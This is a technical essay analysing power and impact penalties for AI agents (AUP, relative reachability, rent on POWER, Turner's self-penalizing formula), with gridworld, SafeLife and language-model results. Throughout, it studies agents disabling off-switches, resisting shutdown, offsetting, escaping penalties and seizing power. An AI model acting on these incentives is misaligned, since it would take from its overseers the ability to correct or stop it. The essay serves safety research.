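After multiplication by λ, the first term on the right is potential-based shaping and makes no difference to the optimal policy. What remains is a charge of

λ × (1 − γ)/γ × POWER(s)

on every step. Charging for increases in power and refunding decreases is therefore equivalent to charging rent on all the power the agent holds.

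Suppose γ is 0.9 and λ is 1. An agent that raises its POWER from 0.5 to 0.75 is penalized 0.25 at once. A rent of about 0.028 per step on the extra power, starting at the next step, has the same discounted total. An agent that later gives up the power gets the penalty back, so its net loss depends on how long it held the power, like the interest someone loses by paying a deposit and getting it back. If γ is 0.99, an agent that holds the extra power for ten steps loses less than 10% of the original penalty.

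As an agent becomes more patient, the rent for a given λ falls towards zero, while the value of permanently earning a little more per step keeps growing because later rewards count for more. A penalty that restrains a short-sighted agent could therefore have almost no effect on a patient one. To keep the rent at 0.1 per step for each unit of POWER, λ has to be 0.9 at a discount rate of 0.9, 9.9 at 0.99 and 99.9 at 0.999.

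The rent also depends on the assumption that power persists under inaction. Suppose power would decay by 5% per step unless the agent maintained it, as computer systems degrade without repairs. A charge relative to doing nothing then covers the maintenance as well, and the rent becomes λ × [(1 − γ)/γ + 0.05]. With γ = 0.99, this is about six times the original rent. If power grows without any action, as invested money might, the extra term is negative, and an agent could let its power build up without being charged for the growth.

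Even with the right λ for a patient agent, rent doesn't reproduce the earlier choice between wings. Take goal B at a discount rate of 0.9. From the atrium, the three-room wing is worth 0.081 more than the two-room wing in total discounted reward. Converting the exposure of 0.46 to the same scale gives a λ of about 3.75, which makes the charge for entering the three-room wing 0.31 higher. One step later, the robot walks into a room and the door locks. Its POWER falls to 1/2 whichever wing it chose, so it gets back the 0.31, worth 0.28 after discounting. The net charge of 0.03 is smaller than the 0.081 advantage, so the robot goes to the three-room wing, whereas the hedge on values sent it to the two-room wing.

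An agent often uses up its power by exercising it. The robot needed the third room as an option only until it made its choice, and the penalty is small for an agent that needs power only briefly. That seems right if the main worry is an agent that steadily accumulates resources and keeps them. It protects much less against an agent that briefly gains a great deal of power and does something irreversible with it.

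A designer could penalize gains in POWER without rewarding losses, but this would not change the robot's choice under goal B. The atrium gives access to all six rooms and has a POWER of about 0.77, more than any of the wings, so the robot loses POWER whichever wing it enters. It would incur no penalty and go to the three-room wing. Penalizing only gains also gives an agent a reason to keep power it might need again, since regaining it would bring a second penalty. Rent has the advantage that giving up power always reduces the agent's penalty.

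### Published relatives of the power charge

The closest published test of such a penalty is a short additional experiment by Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli. Their "power penalty" subtracts the change, relative to doing nothing, in average attainable utility across 20 randomly generated auxiliary goals. It therefore rewards decreases, whereas attainable utility preservation penalises decreases and increases alike.

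Turner and colleagues tested the power penalty in two small gridworlds. In one, the direct route to the goal pushes a crate irreversibly into a corner, and in the other, the agent can bump into a person who is walking back and forth. In both, the power penalty produced the same behaviour as attainable utility preservation until the experiment revealed the agent's true objective. This is a little surprising for the crate, since getting it stuck should reduce what the agent can achieve for most random goals, and the power penalty rewards such reductions. The episodes also lasted only 20 steps at a discount rate of 0.996, so the total penalty would have depended mostly on how much the agent's power changed from start to finish, and very little on the power it held in between. Two environments this small can't establish how the penalties would differ elsewhere.

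The same work contains a theorem in which the rent has the opposite sign. It considers an assistant that doesn't yet know its true objective and has a fixed probability p of learning it at each step. Until then, the assistant does best by maximising

(1 − p) × average reward + p × average attainable utility

in each state, with a discount rate of (1 − p)γ. Substituting the relationship between average attainable utility and POWER turns this into the average reward plus pγ/(1 − γ) × POWER. In other words, the assistant should receive a subsidy for power. If p is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the subsidy is 0.99 per step for each unit of POWER, as large as the rent that a λ of 98 would impose.

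The subsidy exists because power helps the assistant do well at whatever it later learns people want. A rent of the same size would cancel the subsidy and leave the assistant with no reason to keep its options open, so a power hedge might make an AI system careless about preserving things its users would need if they changed their minds. But Turner and colleagues warn that an agent sharing an environment with people might use its power to stop them from correcting it. Their theorem rules this out by assuming that the agent will receive the true objective whatever it does. Whether to tax or subsidise an assistant's power depends largely on whether that assumption holds.

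### A price or a cap

Rent and subtraction both penalize power, but an agent can still acquire as much as it wants if it accepts the penalty. A cap instead forbids the agent from entering any state where POWER exceeds a set limit, and leaves it free to pursue its goal within that limit.

The penalty and the cap can lead to different choices even when the designer can set either at any level. Suppose a robot with goal A is penalized for POWER, with the penalty on the same scale as the exposure b. It takes the three-room wing if the penalty is below 1.2 and the one-room wing if it is above 1.2. No penalty sends it to the two-room wing, because that wing is worth only slightly more than the one-room wing and far less than the three-room wing. A cap of 0.7 does send it there, and it earns 0.7 per step. As the penalty rises, a robot with goal B moves to the two-room wing at 0.12 and then to the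 one-room wing at 0.6.

In *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, TurnTrout (2020) proves the general version for any measure of impact. Every plan that is best under some fixed penalty per unit of impact is also best under some cap on impact, but the reverse is not true. This is because a per-unit penalty makes an agent weigh each increase in impact against the value it adds. In TurnTrout's example, someone can earn $20 by mowing a lawn for an hour or $45 by delivering newspapers for four hours. Delivering newspapers pays $11.25 an hour, but it brings in only $25 more than mowing for three more hours of work, or $8.33 an hour. A person who values an hour at $10 should mow the lawn. Similarly, an agent penalized for power will stop when the next increase isn't worth the added penalty, even if the total gain would have been worth the total penalty.

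The argument for a penalty rather than a fixed limit is that tasks differ in how much power they need. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) uses the example of an agent that has to make an omelette. A rule that it must never make its starting state unreachable would forbid breaking eggs, however large the reward for the omelette. With a penalty, the agent can break the eggs and still has a reason not to break a vase just to save a few steps. A cap on POWER can be similarly inflexible. In the robot's original building, a cap of 0.7 would make the library unreachable, because the only route crosses the landing, where POWER is 0.75. Rent would instead penalize the robot for the single step it spends there.

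The argument for a cap is that a penalty can fail if the reward is large enough. In a comment on TurnTrout's post, Donald Hobson imagined a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would probably involve taking over the universe. He preferred a constraint for that reason. TurnTrout replied that utility in the model lies between 0 and 1. This answers the objection, because a penalty can then work as a cap. If the penalty is impact divided by an allowance, any plan that exceeds the allowance has a penalty above 1, which is more than the plan's utility can be, so doing nothing is better. But this protection depends on knowing the largest total reward an agent could obtain. At a discount rate of 0.99, an agent that can receive a reward of up to 1 per step has a possible total of 100, so a penalty scaled for a total of 1 would be far too small.

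Both approaches still require choosing a level. TurnTrout suggests starting with a very small allowance and raising it slowly until the agent does something useful. This leaves some room for error if utilities lie between 0 and 1, every catastrophic plan has at least ten times the impact of the reasonable plans, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ by at least 0.3 in utility. Under those conditions, the allowance at which a catastrophe could first become optimal is at least three times the allowance at which a reasonable plan does.

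POWER may not provide such a wide gap, because it can't exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. For an agent that already has a POWER of 0.9, even a complete takeover would add at most 0.1, so a reasonable plan would have to add less than 0.01 to satisfy the condition. A designer could use an index that keeps rising at high levels of power, or combine the two approaches by charging rent up to a cap. The rent would give the agent a reason to stay well below the cap, and the cap would limit the damage if the rent were too low.

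## Impact penalties as approximate hedges

Researchers began subtracting changes in an agent's abilities from its reward several years before the power penalty, but their aim was to prevent side effects. A designer who rewards a robot for crossing a room can't list everything it might break on the way. An impact penalty replaces the list with a single term that penalises the robot for changing what it could do afterwards. Two of these penalties, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP), contain most of what a power hedge needs, including an index of ability and a weight that acts as the hedge ratio.

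### Relative reachability

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* builds its penalty from the number of steps between states. In a predictable environment, if the quickest route from state x to state y takes N steps, the reachability of y from x is γ^N. It is 0 if the agent can't get there at all. The penalty compares the agent's current state with a baseline state, such as the one it would be in if it had done nothing:

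penalty = average over all states y of max(reachability of y from the baseline − reachability of y from the current state, 0)

Because the penalty takes the maximum with 0, only losses count. In the robot's building, with γ at 0.9, climbing to the landing instead of waiting in the hall puts the hall and the cupboard out of reach. Their reachabilities were 1 and 0.9, respectively, so the average loss over the six places is about 0.32. Entering the cupboard puts the other five places out of reach, and the average loss is about 0.72.

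A simpler penalty would depend only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state. This fails in a gridworld where a crate blocks the way to the goal. Whichever way the agent pushes the crate, the agent ends up on the other side and can't restore the original position, so the simple penalty is always at its maximum. The agent therefore takes the shortest route, which wedges the crate in a corner. Relative reachability penalises cornering the crate more, because the agent can then no longer reach any state in which the crate is somewhere else.

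Relative reachability has the wrong sign as a hedge against power. It penalizes the robot most for entering the cupboard, where the robot has the least power, and does not penalize it for becoming able to do more.

### Attainable utility preservation

AUP measures the ability to achieve goals instead of the ability to reach states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals. Q_i(s, a) is the attainable utility of auxiliary goal i if the agent takes action a in state s and then does its best for that goal, and ∅ is the no-op. The agent's new reward is

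R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

where

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

Suppose the robot is in the hall and the auxiliary goals are the original four, each rewarding a single room. If it waits one step, the three upstairs goals are worth 7.29 each and the cupboard goal is worth 8.1, so SCALE is 29.97. Climbing the stairs raises each upstairs goal to 8.1 and lowers the cupboard goal to 0. The sizes of these changes add up to 10.53, which is 0.35 of SCALE. With λ at 0.67, the robot loses about 0.24 reward for climbing.

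SCALE makes the penalty a proportion of what the agent could already achieve, so multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten doesn't change the penalty. It also means that a given gain brings a smaller penalty when the agent already has a lot of power. An agent that doubles all its attainable utilities in one step gets a penalty of λ, but if it doubles them in ten equal percentage steps, the penalties add up to only about 0.72λ before discounting.

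The agent can learn all these values together by Q-learning, a standard method that improves estimates through trial and error. After each action, it takes the reward it just received under each auxiliary goal and adds γ times the best value it currently expects from the next state under that goal. It moves its old estimate for the goal part of the way towards this sum. It then does the same for R_AUP, using the current auxiliary estimates to calculate the penalty. Turner and colleagues prove that all the estimates converge, given enough exploration and a suitable schedule of learning rates.

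### Gains, losses or both

AUP counts gains and losses of ability alike, but a designer could choose differently. An original calculation for the robot in the hall gives these penalties, before multiplying by λ:

| Changes that count | Climbing to the landing | Entering the cupboard |
|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses (AUP) | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| Losses only | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Gains only | 0.08 | 0.03 |
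| Gains minus losses (power penalty) | −0.19 | −0.70 |

The power penalty in the last row is the closest to a financial hedge because, unlike AUP, it rewards the robot for losing power. A robot with no task would stay in the hall under AUP but lock itself in a room under the power penalty.

Relative reachability counts only losses, which might suit someone worried about side effects. *Conservative Agency* also counts gains, so that the penalty covers avoiding shutdown. If an agent hides from designers who are about to switch it off, it gains the ability to pursue every auxiliary goal, compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would leave it free to hide. Counting both gains and losses discourages the agent from avoiding shutdown without rewarding it for shutting itself down, but it also discourages improvements that people would welcome.

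A penalty on gains alone matches the worry about power more closely, but it would do little to prevent side effects, since an agent could break any number of vases without being penalized. A later variant applies such a penalty to the agent's own goal.

AUP also measures the agent's abilities rather than those of the people around it, which is odd for a method meant to prevent side effects. A broken vase matters mainly because its owner can no longer use it. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner said that people's options are much harder to specify than a robot's. He also argued that people's losses are limited as long as they can correct the robot and it can still do the right thing. A power hedge doesn't have this difficulty, because it needs to measure only the agent's own abilities.

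### What to compare an action with

A change in ability has to be measured from some baseline. The *starting-state baseline* compares the agent's situation with the one it began in, so it also penalises the agent for changes it didn't cause. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* tests this with a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner. Eating the sushi would put many states out of reach, so the agent takes the dish off the belt before the diner can eat it.

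The *inaction baseline* is the situation that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. The diner eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent leaves it alone. But this baseline causes a different problem with a second conveyor belt, which carries a vase that will fall off the end and break. The agent gets a reward for taking the vase off the belt. After the rescue, the vase is intact, but it would be broken in the baseline. The penalty applies on every step while this difference lasts, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Researchers call this *offsetting*.

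The *stepwise inaction baseline*, which AUP uses, compares each action with doing nothing at that step alone. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact, so the agent incurs no further penalty and has no reason to put it back. Futures contracts work similarly, because each day's settlement starts from the previous day's price. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses this baseline because it penalises each action only once and never penalises inaction.

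For a power hedge, some offsetting is desirable. Under the inaction baseline, the penalty lasts as long as the difference does, like the rent described earlier, so an agent that gives up its access or resources after a task is responding as intended. The stepwise baseline combined with absolute changes discourages this, because it penalises an agent both for gaining an ability and for later giving it up.

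Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, has moved towards this view. In an AXRP interview, she gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it then does nothing, wind or burglars may get in. The stepwise baseline treats this as normal, so it penalises the agent for closing the door. Krakovna now favours something closer to the original inaction baseline, and partly blames the vase problem on a reward given for rescuing the vase but not for keeping it intact.

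The designer must then separate the results of a task, which should last, from the means, which the agent should undo. An agent would also be offsetting if it cured cancer and then killed as many people as cancer would have killed. Krakovna said she didn't have a good answer to this.

Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. An agent driving along a winding road would soon crash if it did nothing. A penalty on losses would then not count coffee spilled in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. AUP could even penalise the agent for steering, because surviving leaves it able to do much more than crashing would.

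### Delayed effects and the off-switch

Comparing actions one step at a time can miss effects that take longer to appear. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays switched on, and the agent will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. At a discount rate of 0.996, disabling the switch immediately is worth 250 under this goal. Turner and colleagues calculate that waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. Before scaling, the penalty for disabling it is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250.

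A hedge based on one-step changes in POWER would have the same weakness. POWER is calculated as if the agent will use its opportunities, so if the agent can disable the switch at any time, its POWER already includes the value of staying on, and actually disabling the switch adds very little.

One solution is for the agent to simulate taking the action and then doing nothing for several steps, and to compare its abilities at the end with those it would have after doing nothing throughout. It is still running if it takes the action and has shut down if it doesn't, so the penalty is large. This requires a model of the environment, and a nine-step simulation misses anything that happens on the tenth step. The relative reachability work instead takes a discounted average over the whole simulated future.

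### The gridworld experiments

The two main experiments on AUP date from 2019 and 2020, and their agents were far simpler than today's language-model agents. The first used five gridworlds, each with one possible mistake:

- pushing a crate into a corner
- bumping into a person who is walking back and forth
- disabling an off-switch
- rescuing a vase and then putting it back on the belt
- stopping a pallet on its way to a person

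In each trial, Turner and colleagues drew 30 auxiliary goals at random, giving every state a reward between 0 and 1. The agent learned over 6,000 episodes with λ at 0.67, and they averaged its performance over 50 trials. They also tested versions that changed one design choice at a time:

| Penalty | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with simulated futures | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
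| AUP with one-step comparison | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Most of the failures follow from the incentives already described. The agent that learned by trial and error, without a model, used the one-step comparison and failed the off-switch test. The starting-state result is less clear, because in the experiments on relative reachability, agents left the off-switch alone under every penalty with a starting-state baseline, including the one based on attainable utility. The outcome evidently depends on implementation details as well as the choice of baseline.

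When λ was above 1, the one-step agent never finished a task by reaching the goal. Reaching the goal ends the episode, and the agent can't achieve any auxiliary goal after that. PENALTY then equals SCALE, so the reward for finishing is 1 − λ. A power penalty with the same scaling would make that reward 1 + λ, since finishing gives up all the agent's power. It would also give a reward of λ for ending the episode in any other way, including shutdown.

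A later test suggests that AUP can leave an agent with more power than it would otherwise have. Turner and colleagues let agents act for ten steps before giving them a new goal, and scored them on 1,000 random goals. In the crate gridworld, the AUP agent scored higher than an unpenalised agent on 78% of the goals. In the gridworld with the walking person, it did so on only 49%. AUP is meant to preserve ability, but in the hedging analogy a gain in power corresponds to greater exposure to the market, which a hedge is supposed to reduce.

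### SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in SafeLife, where the agent builds or removes patterns of living cells that evolve by their own rules. SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in the gridworlds. The agent's reward did not depend on green cells, and the side-effect score measured how far the green patterns ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

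Random rewards for individual states would have been too hard to learn in such a large environment, so the agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary goal. The agent spent a million steps learning to achieve it, then trained on its actual task with λ rising from 0.001 to 0.1.

On the easiest building task, AUP caused 27.8% of the side effects that the same learning algorithm caused without a penalty. On a version with more green cells, it caused 63% of the side effects and earned less reward. On a version where new cells appeared at random, it caused 39% of the side effects and earned 111% of the reward. On the fourth task, removing red cells, AUP prevented only about a quarter of the side effects. A crude penalty on any change from the initial state prevented far more of them,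 but earned less reward.

Turner and colleagues also varied the final value of λ on the easiest task, in a separate set of runs:

| Final λ | Reward | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 31.4 | 4.25 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Removing the first half of the side effects barely reduced the agent's reward, but removing half of the remainder eliminated more than half of the reward. At the highest penalty settings, the agent stopped moving.

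Adding auxiliary goals reduced reward from 30.9 with one goal to 9.6 with four and 0.2 with eight, even though a broader index should measure general ability better. This surprised Turner and colleagues, who had no firm explanation for it.

### λ as a hedge ratio

Designers have no equivalent of an estimated beta for choosing λ. *Conservative Agency* loosely interprets λ as the designers' belief about how badly they may have specified the reward. In the relative reachability experiments, the researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty in each gridworld and kept the one that scored best on a performance measure hidden from the agent. This shows that a suitable weight often exists, but designers would have no such measure for a mistake they hadn't foreseen.

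AUP also uses the same λ whatever the agent's own goal is. In the robot's building, the library and cupboard goals have power exposures of opposite signs, but AUP penalises both. The total discounted penalty is 0.98λ for going to the library and 0.76λ for going to the cupboard.

That isn't necessarily a fault. In the building with three wings, a flat hedge ratio reduced power more than ratios fitted to each goal. But that ratio applied to power itself, while most of AUP's penalty in the robot's building is for losing options.

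Developers might not keep to λ even if it is well chosen. Turner said on AXRP that competing firms would each face pressure to allow their systems a little more impact, and that he expected some to allow too much.

### Penalties on language-model agents

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies the form of AUP to language-model agents. A main model scores the available actions by usefulness, and several weaker models score them on other criteria. An action's penalty is the sum, over the weaker models, of the absolute difference between the model's score for that action and its score for a cautious baseline action. The agent takes the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty.

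Their method adjusts λ during use:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss measures the harm from the last action, α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η sets the size of each adjustment to λ. λ rises after a harmful action and falls after a harmless one. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average loss settles at or below α. The proof assumes that the baseline action is harmless and that the agent always chooses it when λ is large enough.

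The method was tested on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for unethical actions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. In one game, the violation rate fell from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. In another, it fell from 30% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of its reward. Always choosing the safest action would have kept 57%, so the method kept a little under half of the extra reward the agent had earned by taking risks.

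We can learn little about power from these results, because the weaker models rated how acceptable each action was, and nothing measured what the agent would be able to achieve afterwards. The baseline action was also chosen by counting ethical violations, which the method was meant to reduce. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, since it learns from losses. An agent that seized a great deal of power might not leave anyone able to raise λ.

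A smaller experiment in the same work does use attainable utilities. An agent crosses a grid inhabited by eight species, which are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. With λ fixed at 0.2, the agent did more harm in summer than one with an adjustable λ (88 against 61). In winter it did less harm (19 against 55) but waited for up to 33 steps at a time. Each agent had only one 70-step run per season, so the results illustrate the problem with a fixed λ but don't show how large it usually is.

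*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) avoids having to finely balance the penalty against the task. It proposes an agent with five separate objectives, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping its off-switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. The low-impact objective is a version of AUP for agents that are uncertain about the state of the world. The objectives' weights are far enough apart that task reward can't outweigh the other four. In hedging terms, this is closer to banning certain positions than to choosing a hedge ratio. The guarantees are theoretical and depend on how accurately the agent learns each objective.

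Other recent work on language-model agents focuses on whether they can undo their actions. *POLAR* (2026) searches for later tool calls that would reverse or compensate for a proposed one, and uses the result to decide whether to allow it. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) has developers declare in advance how reversible each type of action is, and cites relative reachability as a precedent. Both address losses, but an agent could gain a lot of power through easily reversed actions, such as opening accounts.

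*RLVP* (2026) trains agents with a penalty for breaking listed rules, such as a rule to check a condition before acting. In one test, this reduced harmful actions about sixfold. Verifying whether an agent broke a rule is easier than verifying a change in attainable utility, but someone has to think of every rule, which is the problem impact penalties were meant to solve. None of these methods penalises a language-model agent for becoming more able to achieve goals in general.

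### Value-neutral and power-neutral

AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub) doubted that adding an impact penalty to a training objective would help if the trained system ended up with a different goal from the one in training. The same doubt applies to a power hedge. Hubinger was more interested in using the quantities in AUP to check whether an optimisation procedure is *value-neutral*, meaning that it doesn't help some goals more than others. For example, an AI system that was much better at easily specified goals could gradually shift resources away from everything else people care about.

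Hubinger measures this by giving the procedure each goal in turn and calculating how much better it does than a policy of doing nothing. The standard deviation of these gains across goals is the measure of neutrality, and it is 0 when every goal gains equally. AUP starts from similar differences but takes the mean of their absolute values. Three imaginary actions that affect four goals show how the measures differ:

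| Changes in attainable utility | AUP (mean absolute change) | Change in average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2, +2, +2, +2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| +2, +2, −2, −2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| −2, −2, −2, −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The first action only increases power, while the second helps some goals at the expense of others. AUP penalises both equally. A power hedge would penalise only the first, and a test of value-neutrality would flag only the second.

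The split between power and residuals explains the pattern. For the goals in the index, the change in average is the change in POWER, while the standard deviation reflects differences in exposure and changes in the residuals. AUP's mean absolute change combines all of these. If the auxiliary goals are the ones in the index, it is at least as large as the absolute change in POWER. A low AUP penalty then guarantees that an action has little effect on power, but a high one may have nothing to do with power.

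A value-neutral optimiser helps all goals equally, whereas a power-neutral objective removes the reward for whatever helps all goals. A commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out that avoiding deactivation is good for almost every goal, so it produces very little spread in how much different goals benefit. An AI system that resisted shutdown could therefore look almost perfectly value-neutral, even though resisting shutdown is one of the main things a power hedge should discourage.

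## Penalising an agent for becoming better at its own goal

An AI system that resisted shutdown would probably do so to keep pursuing its own goal. In a 2020 review of the original 2018 post on AUP, Turner (TurnTrout) proposed dropping AUP's auxiliary goals and asked what would happen if an agent maximised a utility function while penalising itself for becoming more able to maximise it. Designers already know the goal they have given the agent, so they would no longer have to choose a set of other goals.

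The proposal depends on the conjecture in TurnTrout (2020), *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives". A catastrophe here means something that destroys an agent's ability to get what it wants. For example, an agent that makes paperclips may take resources people need, even though it doesn't aim to harm them. If most catastrophes would happen this way, an agent with no reason to gain power would have little reason to cause one, and the penalty could be defined without reference to human values.

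### From auxiliary goals to the agent's own

Turner reached the final formula in four changes. The first puts the agent's own goal in place of the auxiliary goals:

penalty = λ × |Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, ∅)| / Q*(s, ∅)

Here Q* has the same meaning as Q_i in AUP, but for the agent's own goal. A capable agent might find a way to become much better at its own goal without becoming measurably better at any auxiliary goal. A penalty on increases in Q* would still apply in that case, because Q* measures how well the agent can achieve its own goal.

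The agent would be maximising the penalised objective, however, so it might seek power that helps with that objective alone. Turner points out that the penalty only ever subtracts, so in every state the attainable utility under the penalised objective is at most the attainable utility under the original goal. If the agent can attain 50 under the original goal in some state, it can't attain 60 under the penalised objective. But if it can currently attain only 20 under the penalised objective, it could raise that to 50 without improving its prospects for the original goal, for instance by arranging to escape future penalties. Turner noticed this gap but didn't think it was a big problem.

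The next change leaves out immediate reward. Suppose a robot earns 1 each time it hands someone a cup of tea, and can always hand over another on the next step. Serving tea is worth 1 more than doing nothing, so the formula above penalises it, although the robot's prospects afterwards are the same either way. Turner therefore compares only what comes next:

penalty = λ × |V*(s_a) − V*(s_∅)| / Q*(s, ∅)

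V* is the attainable utility of the agent's own goal, s_a is the state that follows the action, and s_∅ is the state that follows the no-op. Hubinger pointed out that this penalty is safe only if the agent can safely take whatever reward is immediately available.

Turner then replaces the denominator. Dividing by Q*(s, ∅) shrinks the penalty as the agent becomes more powerful, although the last gains may be the most dangerous. On a scale from 0 to 1, Turner suggests, an agent might get from 0.5 to 0.9 by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, but getting from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably involve taking power from people. The numerator can also be tiny if the agent could do the same thing one step later, as with the off-switch. The new denominator is the cost of inaction, meaning what the agent loses by doing nothing for one step:

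penalty = λ × |V*(s_a) − V*(s_∅)| / [V*(s) − Q*(s, ∅)]

The loss from doing nothing is also tiny when the agent could act a step later, so the ratio doesn't vanish. For the library robot in the hall, climbing the stairs raises attainable utility from 8.1 to 9. Dividing this increase by the old denominator, 7.29, gives a penalty of 0.12λ, while dividing it by the loss from doing nothing, 0.81, gives 1.11λ. If doing nothing is already optimal, the new denominator is zero, and Turner has the agent do nothing.

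The last change counts only increases:

penalty = λ × max(V*(s_a) − V*(s_∅), 0) / [V*(s) − Q*(s, ∅)]

Following a cautious plan often lowers the agent's prospects of achieving its own goal, as does using up a one-off opportunity for reward. Designers have no reason to discourage either. Turner also thought that the choice of no-op would matter little, and that even a random action could serve as the baseline unless it systematically helped the agent.

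### Two small tests

Turner tested the final formula in the off-switch gridworld. With ordinary AUP and a one-step comparison, the agent disables the switch and completes the level whenever λ is at most 1. With the final formula, it does so only when λ is at most 0.125.

The improvement may have little to do with the switch. Ordinary AUP's threshold of 1 comes from its penalty for finishing the level. The final formula drops that penalty but penalises following the best route. If the penalty for each step of that route is about λ, eight steps at λ = 0.125 cancel the whole reward of 1. A longer route would then lower the threshold even with no switch to disable.

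An agent that leaves the switch alone can't finish this level, so the test can't show whether the formula allows useful work without a gain in power. Krakovna suggested a better test, in which an agent could put a strawberry on a plate, do the same while taking over the world, or do nothing. With a good penalty, the agent would plate the strawberry without taking over the world at some setting of λ, whereas with a bad one it would switch directly from taking over the world to doing nothing as λ rose.

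The other test used the agent's own reward as the auxiliary goal in SafeLife, before any of the later changes to the formula. The agent earned about as much reward and caused about as many side effects as an agent with no penalty, because changes in its ability to earn reward did not correlate with the damage it did. A single random goal works better. Turner and colleagues suspect this is because destroying patterns makes many different goals harder to achieve. The agent's own reward does not depend on the green patterns, so it is an unusually bad goal for detecting damage to them.

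### Pursuing a goal without getting better at it

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the underlying idea made sense. An agent optimises for something by acting over time to get as much of it as possible, and becomes more able to do so by acting now so that there can be more of it later. In Shah's view, the two differ only in actions that bring immediate reward. Penalising an agent for becoming more able therefore leaves it either taking whatever reward is within immediate reach or doing nothing.

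Shah had worried about useless agents before, in a comment on TurnTrout's 2018 post. Utility in that post could not exceed 1, and Shah noted that a constant penalty of 1.01 would meet all but one of the criteria proposed for a good impact measure.

The difficulty is worse for an agent with perfect foresight. If it knows exactly what will happen and follows its best plan, nothing changes its expectations, so it never discovers that it can achieve more than it thought. Auxiliary goals avoid this problem because the agent isn't pursuing them, and its prospects of achieving them rise and fall. For the agent's own goal, designers have to compare its plan with a worse alternative, such as doing nothing for one step. Shah expected the results to depend heavily on the environment.

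Turner replied with the example of a factory manager whose employer wants a lot of paperclips this month, but will fire the manager for increasing production capacity or upgrading the machines. The manager doesn't have to be short-sighted, and can foresee problems and prevent them. Turner then compared three plans:

- make 10 paperclips a day
- make 10 a day, while taking over the planet and running a conglomerate that could make millions but never does
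- take over the planet and actually make millions a day

The conglomerate that never uses its capacity makes no more paperclips than the modest factory, but it has far more power. So output and the capacity for output are different, and an employer could object to one but not the other.

Shah answered that the instruction makes sense only because the employer has named the forbidden actions, and that even then its meaning is unclear. He asked whether the manager may repair a broken machine, buy another factory, make people work longer hours, use propaganda to persuade others to hand over their paperclips, or use a new source of steel that reduces defects. He also asked what it would mean to optimise for curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it.

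Turner called these good questions but still thought the idea had some merit. In a later discussion, Turner compared the agent to a walker who starts at 1,050 feet above sea level and may explore only land between 1,000 and 1,400 feet. This comparison and the threat to fire the manager both describe a cap on power, whereas Turner's formula penalises each gain in power. A cap also requires a measure of power that doesn't depend on how well the agent is doing at its own goal, so the agent's prospects for that goal can't serve as the measure.

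### What the formula penalises

Shah also applied the final formula to a predictable world where rewards depend only on the state, as in the robot's building. If a is the best action, V*(s) equals R(s) + γV*(s_a), while Q*(s, ∅) equals R(s) + γV*(s_∅). The loss from inaction, V*(s) − Q*(s, ∅), is therefore γ times the numerator of the penalty. So whenever acting is better than waiting, the penalty for the best action is λ/γ, whether or not the action gains any power.

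For example, the library robot receives a penalty of 1.11λ for climbing the stairs. A robot with the cupboard goal receives the same penalty for locking itself in the cupboard, although doing so lowers its POWER from 0.743 to 0.5.

With discounting, the penalties for following the best plan forever add up to at most λ/[γ(1 − γ)], or about 11λ at a discount rate of 0.9, so an agent may still follow its best plan if λ is low enough. Shah concluded that the total would be infinite, but that calculation leaves the penalties undiscounted. The more serious problem with the penalty is that it doesn't depend on power.

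Shah thought the result was more like satisficing, where an agent settles for something good enough. Suppose a robot on the landing would get a reward of 1 per step in the library and 0.85 per step in the office. Entering the library raises its attainable utility from 9 to 10 and incurs a penalty of 1.11λ. Entering the office lowers it to 8.5 and incurs no penalty. If λ is above about 1.2, the robot settles for the office, even though it has equally little power in both rooms.

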